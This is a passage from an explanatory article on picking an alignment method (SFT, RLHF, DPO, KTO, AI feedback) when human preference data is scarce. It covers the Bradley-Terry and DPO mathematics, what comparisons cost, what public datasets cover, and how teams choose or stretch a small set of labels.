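# Choosing an alignment method when preference data is scarce

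## What preference data is and which methods need it

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This gives it wide knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks, because continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Alignment here means bringing those answers into line with what users and developers want, such as following instructions or staying truthful.

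Several of the best-known alignment methods learn from preference data, which consists of judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Human raters usually supply these judgements, and collecting them takes time and money. A team working in a small language or a specialist field may have few or none, so its choice of method depends on what other feedback it can get.

### One judgement, four records

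Suppose a customer writes to a bank's support assistant: "My card doesn't work abroad. What should I do?" The model drafts two answers. Answer A tells the customer to open the app, look for a block on foreign payments, lift it, and phone the bank if that fails. Answer B tells the customer to contact the bank. A rater thinks A is clearly better, and she can record that opinion in several ways.

A preference pair contains the prompt, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rater might give A a 4 and B a 2. Binary feedback could be a thumbs-up on A alone, and the rater need not have seen B. She could also rewrite B to add the missing steps. The prompt and corrected answer then serve as a demonstration of what the model should have written.

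A preference pair records only which of two answers was preferred, not whether either is good. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only the best of those shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters grade how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but developers generally reduce these grades to chosen and rejected before training. Ratings of individual answers are also easy to convert into pairs, by matching the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

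### Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Developers train the model to assign those answers a higher probability, token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used SFT as the first step in building InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors wrote the example answers.

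Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model and adds comparisons. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as separate examples, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together. A count of pairs can therefore overstate how much human judgement a dataset contains.

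To get from comparisons to scores, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y). With y_w for the chosen answer ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"), the probability that a rater prefers y_w is

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning. Predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.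 Scores learned from pairs therefore have no natural zero above which an answer becomes acceptable.

The reward model estimates these scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher.

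Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is to produce the answer than the reference model is. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely write. The number β sets how strongly training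 penalises this divergence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The reinforcement-learning stage needs prompts but no new human labels. All the human judgement in it comes through the reward model, which can score new answers for as long as the team can pay for computing.

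It therefore matters whose answers the raters compared. Preference data is on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. (Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term more strictly, for data from the latest version of the policy.) When Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong player only on comparisons from the beginning of training, which no longer matched its current play, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies went on indefinitely. Lambert cites research that found on-policy data particularly important for language models too, though he adds that the need for it is not well documented. A team using a public dataset built from other models' answers should probably expect less from it than its size suggests.

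### DPO: the same pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rests on a known result. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, tilt them towards high-reward answers, and divide by Z(x) so that they add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it too expensive to compute in practice. But the equation can run backwards, from policy to reward:

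r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both carry the same Z(x) term, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty enters the DPO loss through the reference model rather than as a separate term. The derivation also shows why DPO needs pairs of answers. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels Z(x), which would stay in the formula if each prompt had only one answer.

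For example, suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-ratio is +1 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy now makes the chosen answer about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, which gives a probability of σ(0.2) = 0.55 and a loss of −log 0.55 = 0.60. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. So a fairly large change in the policy has reduced the loss only slightly. At this β, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22 for the probability to reach 0.9.

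DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF, though the models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. DPO saves computing and engineering effort, but it doesn't reduce the need for preference pairs, which matters more to a team without data. In its basic form it learns only from the answers in the dataset, whereas an RLHF team can have its reward model score new ones.

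### Why comparisons became the usual input

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but not perform. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of human time. Nobody could easily have demonstrated the right sequence of joint movements. The same reasoning carried over to text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is mostly critical of RLHF, but it still lists as an advantage that judgements can be easier to give than demonstrations.

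Raters also use scales inconsistently. One rater's 3 is another's 4, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. Having one person compare two answers side by side removes much of this inconsistency. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently. They also ran a test in which the simulator supplied exact numerical scores in place of comparisons. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. Because no human gave feedback in that test, it is evidence about how easily a network fits scores of varying size, but not much evidence about how reliable raters are.

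Judging answers is not easy, even if it may be easier than writing them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Casper and colleagues regard poor human judgement on difficult tasks as a fundamental limit of RLHF, and cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. In medicine or law, the person competent to compare two answers may well be the same expensive expert who could have written a good one, in which case much of the saving from collecting comparisons is lost.

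### The scarcity claim

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes preferences as "relatively scarce and expensive to collect in the real world" and notes that RLHF and DPO, the methods then shown to work best, take this kind of data as input. This framing of the problem prompted much of the work on alternatives.

The claim is about both cost and scarcity, and the support for each is different. The source cited for it, Casper and colleagues, argues that budgets for human feedback of any kind are finite, so developers must trade quality against other things, such as including long conversations. That is a good reason to think preferences are expensive, but a weaker reason to think pairs are scarcer than other kinds of feedback. The better argument for scarcity is that a chatbot normally shows its user one answer, which the user can like or dislike but has nothing to compare with.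 To get a pair, someone has to generate a second answer and persuade a person to read both.

Comparisons are now considered expensive to collect, though they were introduced as a cheap form of feedback. Much of the cost seems to come from the material being compared rather than the comparison format. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, but they were watching clips one or two seconds long. Reading two long answers about contract law takes more time and requires a more highly paid reader.

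"Shown to work best" also needs a qualification. In the same paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared alignment methods on two families of models and found that, up to 7 billion parameters, these methods added virtually nothing to SFT alone. They caution that the gains would probably have been larger if the SFT data had been less similar to the preference data.

Not all methods depend on human comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues propose, trains on binary feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes AI feedback, in which a language model (the judge) supplies the preferences. The judge is often guided by written principles or by a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Where a program can check an answer, the result can serve as a verifiable reward. A program can also build preference pairs.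 In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only, where a line of code can check which of two answers complied.

Data in one form can sometimes be converted to another, mostly in one direction. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source training library TRL, includes recipes for splitting a preference pair into two answers, each marked good or bad, or for keeping only the chosen answer as a demonstration. It has no recipe for turning individually marked answers into pairs. The manual also warns users to check, before splitting pairs, that every chosen answer is actually good and every rejected one is actually bad. The table lists what each method needs before any conversion.

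| Method | Input it needs | Who must supply it |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations: prompts with good answers | People who can write or correct an answer, or a source of existing good answers |
| RLHF | Preference pairs for the reward model, then prompts alone | Raters who read and compare at least two answers per prompt |
| DPO | Preference pairs | The same raters as for RLHF |
| KTO | Binary marks on single answers | Users or raters who see one answer at a time |
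| AI feedback | Prompts and written criteria | Someone who knows the field well enough to write the criteria, plus a capable judge model |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Prompts and a checking program | Someone who can write tests or provide known final answers |

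## Estimating what a preference dataset would cost

RLHF and DPO both need preference pairs, so a team considering either method first has to work out whether it can get them. Price is the obvious obstacle, but a team with enough money can still lack usable data.

### Money, coverage and staleness

Some teams can find suitable raters but can't pay for enough of their time. Others work on a task, language or field for which nobody has collected comparisons. A dataset can also be stale, meaning it covers the right subject but its answers came from another model or a much older version of the team's own.

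The bank with the support assistant could run into all of these problems in turn. It can download tens of thousands of comparisons for free, but if none of them concern blocked cards, it has to pay for new ones. After training on those, the model stops making some of the mistakes the raters saw and starts making others, so the bank needs judgements on new answers to improve the model further.

Cheaper labels help a team that is short of money, but they help less with coverage, which requires annotators who know the field or the language. Preference data also goes stale as the model changes, so the team has to keep buying more. This is less of a problem with demonstrations. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that developers train a base model on them directly, so they needn't come from the model in training.

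### Buying comparisons from a vendor

Teams can hire their own raters or buy comparisons from a data-labelling company such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the raters. Lambert, who commissioned human data at Hugging Face, says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch every week. Buyer and vendor spend the early weeks refining what they ask of the raters, and the buyer should expect to discard much of the first batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the data improving the model.

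That schedule is hard for a first-time team, which needs working training code, evaluations and a plan for using the data before the first batch arrives. Otherwise, it can't tell the vendor what to change. According to Lambert, some newcomers reach the last weeks without a clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model they don't trust. Postponing the work is also difficult, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and buyers have to book raters for mathematics or coding weeks in advance.

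A small team may struggle to get a contract, because vendors have a limited supply of raters and favour customers with large budgets, well-known names or the prospect of more business later. Vendors often discount the first batches, so a cost estimate based on a pilot may be too low. Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. The default terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the results openly, which could make the purchase pointless for a university that wanted to share its dataset.

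All this is one practitioner's account of a fast-moving market, and he expects the process to become more automated. Still, it suggests that the price per comparison understates the real cost, because a team also pays for discarded batches and for the engineers who have to be ready when the data arrives.

### What one comparison costs

Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label costs under $0.01, but he gives no calculation. Most other published figures are lower.

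*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human comparison of summaries of a Reddit post cost about $0.67 (304 ÷ 50 × $0.11). The average comparison came to 304 words, and Google Cloud charged about $0.11 per 50 words for human classification at the time. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters and the higher price of experts.

Much of the gap between $0.67 and Lambert's range could come from the length of the material. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset built from real conversations with chatbots. Its raters read an average of 2,638 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,695 characters each. That is roughly 6,000 characters, or 1,000 English words, so one rater's judgement would cost about $2.20 at Google's old rate.

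*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the lowest price for preference pairs, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked existing public pairs, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. They could use search engines and language models, and they prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer. Some of the paper's authors also helped without pay. A team that needs raters to judge the tone of a reply to an angry customer can't count on paying $0.10 a pair.

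*HRLAIF* (2024) gives a cost of ¥6.3, a little under $1, for a preference pair labeled by three annotators. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-annotated example of any kind. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a cost of $416 for hate-speech labels on 5,000 TikTok comments, or $0.083 each. That is a lower bound for a preference pair, because at the raters' wage of £9 an hour it covers about 25 seconds of work, which is too short to read two full answers carefully.

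| Source | Human label | AI label | What the human price buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | $1 to $10 or more | Under $0.01 | One preference |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 | One comparison of short summaries |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 | About ¥0.01 | One pair, with three annotators |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | $0.05 (assumed, for budgeting) | One existing pair, checked with search and AI tools |
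| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 | One annotated example of any kind |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 | $0.001 | One category for one short comment |

In every row, a human label costs more than an AI label, usually ten to several hundred times as much. A later section covers whether AI labels are accurate enough. For a small model, compute adds little to the cost. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rented for $1.75 an hour, which is less than $0.0002 per example.

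### A worked estimate

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to handle eight tasks in ten languages and decides on 1,000 comparisons for each combination. It needs 8 × 10 × 1,000 = 80,000 comparisons, which would cost $80,000 to $800,000 at Lambert's prices. Three rounds, each with answers from the latest version of the model, would cost $240,000 to $2.4 million. An AI judge could label one round for under $800.

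A range this wide is no use as a budget, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and halving it halves the bill. (The next section deals with choosing pairs so that fewer will do.) The number of raters per pair matters just as much:

cost of a round = pairs wanted × judgements per pair × price per judgement ÷ share of pairs kept.

Using two raters per pair doubles the cost, and the bank has to decide what to do when they disagree. At the InstructGPT contractors' agreement rate of 73%, two raters would disagree on about 21,600 of the 80,000 pairs. The bank could pay a third rater to settle those, for 181,600 judgements in all. Or it could drop them, in which case it would need to start with about 109,600 pairs, and collect some 219,000 judgements, to end up with 80,000 agreed pairs. Dropping the disputed pairs costs more but leaves cleaner data.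 Before comparing quotes, a buyer should ask whether the price covers one person's judgement or a finished pair.

The need for specialist raters changes the estimate more than anything else. Suppose two of the eight tasks, mortgages and tax, need qualified raters. If these raters cost $120 an hour and spend ten minutes on each comparison, each comparison costs $20. The 20,000 specialist comparisons, a quarter of the dataset, then cost $400,000. The other 60,000 cost $60,000 to $600,000, so the specialist comparisons account for 40% to 87% of the total.

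| Version of the bank's plan | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | $80,000 to $800,000 | $240,000 to $2.4 million |
| Two raters, with a third to settle disagreements | $182,000 to $1.8 million | $545,000 to $5.4 million |
| Two raters, keeping only pairs on which they agree | $219,000 to $2.2 million | $658,000 to $6.6 million |
| One rater, with specialists for two of the tasks | $460,000 to $1 million | $1.4 million to $3 million |

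The $120 is invented, and firm figures for expert pay are hard to find. Wang and colleagues explain how their two vendors set pay but give no rates. Scale AI considers the project, the expertise required and local living costs, while the translation company Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 for each high-quality data point. At that price, the 600 annotations behind SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost $60,000, compared with $360 for the computing. They acknowledge that their figure could be ten times too high. Their estimate is also for producing a training example, which probably takes longer than comparing two existing answers. A team would learn more by timing two or three of its own experts on 50 comparisons and multiplying the time by their pay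 rate.

The bank may run out of time before it runs out of money. The Skywork annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace, a single round of the bank's plan would take 27 to 40 weeks, and by the end the bank might well have replaced the model whose answers the raters were judging. Finishing in six weeks would take more than 13,000 comparisons a week, and the capacity to work at that rate is a large part of what a vendor sells.

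Mixing human and AI labels sharply lowers the cost per label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* considers a budget of $50,000, assuming $0.50 for a human label and $0.05 for an AI label guided by human-labelled examples. That budget would cover either 100,000 human labels or 50,000 human labels and 500,000 AI labels. The second option uses the full budget, so the several million automatically filtered pairs that the paper's example also includes, at $0.01 each, would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

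### What public datasets cover

Before paying for new preference data, a team should check what already exists. According to Lambert, the largest recent human preference datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The latest, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 samples, over four times as many as its predecessor, and its licence allows commercial use. The licence matters to a company like the bank because OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of datasets that GPT-4 labelled.

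Wang and colleagues divide the samples into general tasks (18,638), programming (8,857), science and mathematics (4,918) and languages other than English (8,063). More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to rate science answers, work experience in software engineering to rate code, and fluency in the language to work on the multilingual part.

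Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. They also discarded any pair if a rater thought neither answer was valid. The remaining ratings agreed very closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the researchers had already removed the outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs, so this figure is a poor guide to how often a team's own raters will agree.

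The dataset covers 13 languages besides English, but not Swahili, Hindi or Arabic. Coverage is very uneven, with Chinese making up 30% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2%, or about 170 samples. The dataset also doesn't combine its categories, so it has no programming questions in Korean, for instance. A worse gap for the bank is that the guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Few of the bank's 80 combinations of task and language would get much help from these 40,000 samples.

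Adding more public datasets doesn't fix this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* pooled pairs from over 40 public sources and found that more than 95% were in English. It also found that a reward model trained on all the popular datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on the best single dataset. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes public preference data as scarce and multilingual preference data as scarcer still. It names only two main collections, one of which has 33,000 pairs from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

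Public data is also stale by definition, since the answers come from other people's models. The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this shortage is the least serious of the three, at least for general chat. They trained a reward model on the English part of the data and used it to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, even though none of the 17 models belonged to Meta's Llama family. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. However, the reward model scored fresh answers from Llama throughout that training, an advantage that a team running basic DPO on the same pairs wouldn't have.

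### Large providers and everyone else

Large developers have worked on a different scale for years. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, at an estimated cost of $8 million. At $1 to $10 each, that would pay for 800,000 to 8 million comparisons. *Multilingual Large Language Models* cites Lambert's newsletter for the $8 million estimate, so the estimate doesn't independently confirm his prices. InternLM2-Reward, a Chinese family of reward models, used 2.4 million private pairs in English and Chinese.

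Companies with popular products can also get comparisons without paying raters. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney displays several pictures for each request and trains on the user's choice. Such companies may have more comparisons than they can use, and other developers have too few partly because they lack access to this data. Lambert wrote in 2026 that no open model had come with both its human preference data and a full account of how its developers collected it. He thinks leading laboratories treat the data as a competitive advantage.

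How much a company can collect this way depends on its traffic. If the bank's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, shows two answers in 1% of them, and gets a choice from a tenth of the users who see both, the bank would collect 10 comparisons a day and need about 22 years to reach 80,000. A provider with 100 million conversations a day would collect 100,000 comparisons a day at the same rates.

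Even the largest providers still pay for some judgements. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists, directly or through vendors, despite having the strongest models. Zhu and Kang estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. This ratio probably overstates what one developer spends, because it compares the labelling companies' estimated total revenue with the cost of the final training runs of a handful of models. The spending also covered many kinds of data besides comparisons. Still, companies with millions of users wouldn't spend on this scale if user feedback met all their needs.

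Preference data is therefore most clearly scarce for teams without a popular product, and for small languages and specialist fields. Large providers probably have plenty of comparisons for everyday requests in widely spoken languages. In medicine or law, they face some of the same shortage, because users often can't tell which of two answers is correct. A patient, for example, may only be able to say which one is easier to follow.

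## Getting more from a small number of comparisons

RLHF and DPO may still be options for a team that can afford 6,000 comparisons but not 80,000. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with four public preference datasets, using either every pair or a random tenth. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate was 2.6% before DPO, 17.8% to 18.7% after training on a full dataset, and 16.6% to 19.6% after training on a random tenth, depending on the dataset.

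The smallest of those random tenths held about 6,100 pairs, which would cost $6,100 to $61,000 at Lambert's prices. A modest team could therefore buy enough pairs to get most of the benefit on this benchmark. The benchmark consists of general requests, though, and the bank's mortgage questions may need more pairs.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Suppose the bank has 50,000 unlabelled pairs of draft answers and money for 5,000 labels. It could pick 5,000 pairs at random, or use its current reward model to pick the pairs it expects to learn the most from, a method called active selection.

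The Bradley-Terry model gives a way to measure this. Let d be the score gap between two answers, so that a rater prefers the first with probability p = σ(d). Let y be 1 if she picks the first answer and 0 if she picks the second. The log-likelihood of her choice is

y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to d is y − p. The average of the squared slope is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. Here it is

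average of (y − p)² = p(1 − p).

An even comparison (p = 0.5) has an information value of 0.25, and a lopsided one (p = 0.95) has 0.0475, so one even comparison gives about as much information as five lopsided ones. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons at p = 0.5 and about 526 at p = 0.95.

This is information about one gap, whereas a reward model has to learn a rule that works for all answers. If the score is a weighted sum of features φ of the answer, the information a pair gives about the weights is

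p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ.

Two nearly identical answers have p close to 0.5, but comparing them teaches the model almost nothing because their features barely differ. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) proposes choosing pairs that make the determinant of the total information matrix large. The determinant stays small if any combination of weights remains poorly known, so this rule favours pairs with p near 0.5 but also spreads them over different kinds of answer. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) considers this approach better grounded than heuristic rules.

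Raters disagree most on close pairs, and the formula already accounts for this, since p = 0.5 means that they split evenly. But the calculation is wrong when they split for another reason, such as inattention. Suppose a tired rater skims, and her choices follow σ(βd) with β = 0.2 instead of 1. If the true gap between two answers is 1, she picks the better one only 55% of the time, and her label carries about 0.01 units of information about the gap, compared with 0.20 for an attentive rater. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a label can be as random as a coin toss and reveal arbitrarily little about the gap. When attention is unknown, the labels give information only about the product βd, so a rule that selects evenly split pairs can't be used to distinguish a close pair from a careless rater.

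Close pairs also waste judgements if a team keeps only the pairs on which two raters agree. When a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer (p = 0.5), the two raters agree half the time, so each surviving pair takes four judgements on average, and chance decides which answer is labelled as chosen. At p = 0.95, a surviving pair takes about 2.2 judgements.

Some theoretical work therefore recommends comparing answers whose scores are further apart. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that two answers to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than two answers to the same prompt, which can make the labels more reliable. A rater would judge which answer serves its own prompt better. A reward model can learn from such comparisons, but DPO can't, because Z(x) cancels only when both answers share a prompt.

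Experiments give little reason to use elaborate methods for selecting comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model keeps generating new answers for labelling during training. Picking prompts by uncertainty and then filtering answer pairs by reward margin brought little or no benefit over random choice. The paper attributes this to the strong starting ability of current base models and the rich supply of fresh answers. It tested only one selection strategy, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used models as judges, so a method designed around human raters might do better.

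Which answers the rater compares seems to matter more. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied pairs made by generating N answers to a prompt and matching the best with one of the others. In their main experiment, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 trained a reward model as accurate as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They conclude that teams with few labels should use a large N. But a large N also concentrates the comparisons around the very best answers, so fewer cover the middle of the range. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

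The saving depends on whether people or a model picks the best answer. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues put the maximum at log₂ N, or four, but that is the number of rounds. If people judged every match, 2,048 prompts would require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 they were supposed to replace. In the experiment, a public reward model picked the best answers and its scores counted as the truth, so this step needed no human judgments and had no rating errors.

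The bank could combine these ideas at low cost by drawing prompts at random within each task and language, using a public reward model to pick a strong and a weaker answer from 16 candidates per prompt, and paying a person to judge only that pair.

### Choosing which labelled pairs to train on

A team that already has labels can also train on a subset. Qi and colleagues selected pairs using the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model, which is β times the log-ratio in the DPO loss. They computed this reward for both answers in every pair, using a public DPO-trained model and its checkpoint from before DPO training, and subtracted the rejected answer's reward from the chosen one's. They then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

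Their justification is that the DPO loss gives a pair with gap Δ a weight proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls towards zero as the gap grows. A model therefore learns little from pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

The table compares the selected tenth with a random tenth and with the full dataset. Reward-model accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly in RewardBench, a public test set.

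| Dataset | Pairs in a tenth | Reward-model accuracy, %: selected / random / all | DPO win rate, %: selected / random / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 38,500 | 70.6 / 68.8 / 70.1 | 17.9 / 16.6 / 17.8 |
| Skywork | 7,700 | 75.9 / 71.9 / 78.1 | 20.6 / 19.6 / 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 6,100 | 73.3 / 70.2 / 73.9 | 18.4 / 17.5 / 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 10,000 | 75.2 / 73.9 / 75.6 | 19.9 / 18.6 / 18.7 |

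Selection beat random choice every time, though by only about one point in the DPO tests. For reward models, the full dataset was still better on three of the four datasets. The overall averages also don't show a large loss on reasoning questions, where the reward model trained on the selected Skywork pairs scored 61%, compared with 84% for the one trained on all of them and 63% for the one trained on a random tenth. A team that cares about calculations, as the bank does for mortgages, would have discarded the pairs it needed.

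Qi and colleagues argue for choosing pairs with gaps near zero, where the model is most uncertain, but they rank pairs by the signed gap. Their rule therefore first selects the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the scoring model rates the rejected answer well above the chosen one. Some of these are hard cases, and others are probably labelling mistakes. A small team might do better to have a second rater check these pairs before training on them.

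For a team short of labels, the main limitation is that someone has to label every pair before the selection starts, so the method saves computing time (83 minutes instead of 126 on Skywork, including the selection) but not labeling. It also isn't suited to tiny datasets. Keeping only 5% of SHP, still about 19,000 pairs, lowered reward-model accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%.

### Learning from a few thousand labels, or a few dozen

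Other researchers keep every label and try to extract more from each one. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trains a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer. For each labelled pair of answers, the model produces several judgements without seeing the label. Judgements that match the label count as good and the others as bad. The method pairs every good judgement with every bad one, so two good and three bad judgements make six training pairs from one human label. It then trains the model on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs containing judgements the model wrote with high confidence.

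The researchers used 3,000 labelled pairs from the Skywork dataset and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. They also built a medical set from questions on the website iCliniq, with 3,000 pairs for training and 500 for testing. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer marked as better. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
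| Bradley-Terry reward model, 3,000 pairs | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no extra training | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
| Prometheus 2, a public judge | 72.0 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| GenRM, a public judge | 75.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

GFRIEND's 19-point lead over the ordinary reward model on RewardBench probably overstates the method's advantage. That baseline did worse than guessing on two of the test sets, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. Qi and colleagues got 71.9% on RewardBench from an ordinary reward model with a quarter as many parameters, using 7,700 random pairs from the same Skywork dataset. The comparison with untrained Llama is more informative. GFRIEND beat it by 6 to 15 points on the three public test sets, so the improvement carries over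 to tests that other people designed. The 32-point gain on medicine would matter most to a specialist team, but it is based on 500 pairs that the researchers assembled themselves.

The same three researchers also tried to do without a reward model. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers from 3,000 pairs. The model then writes five reasoned answers to each prompt and scores them by its own uncertainty:

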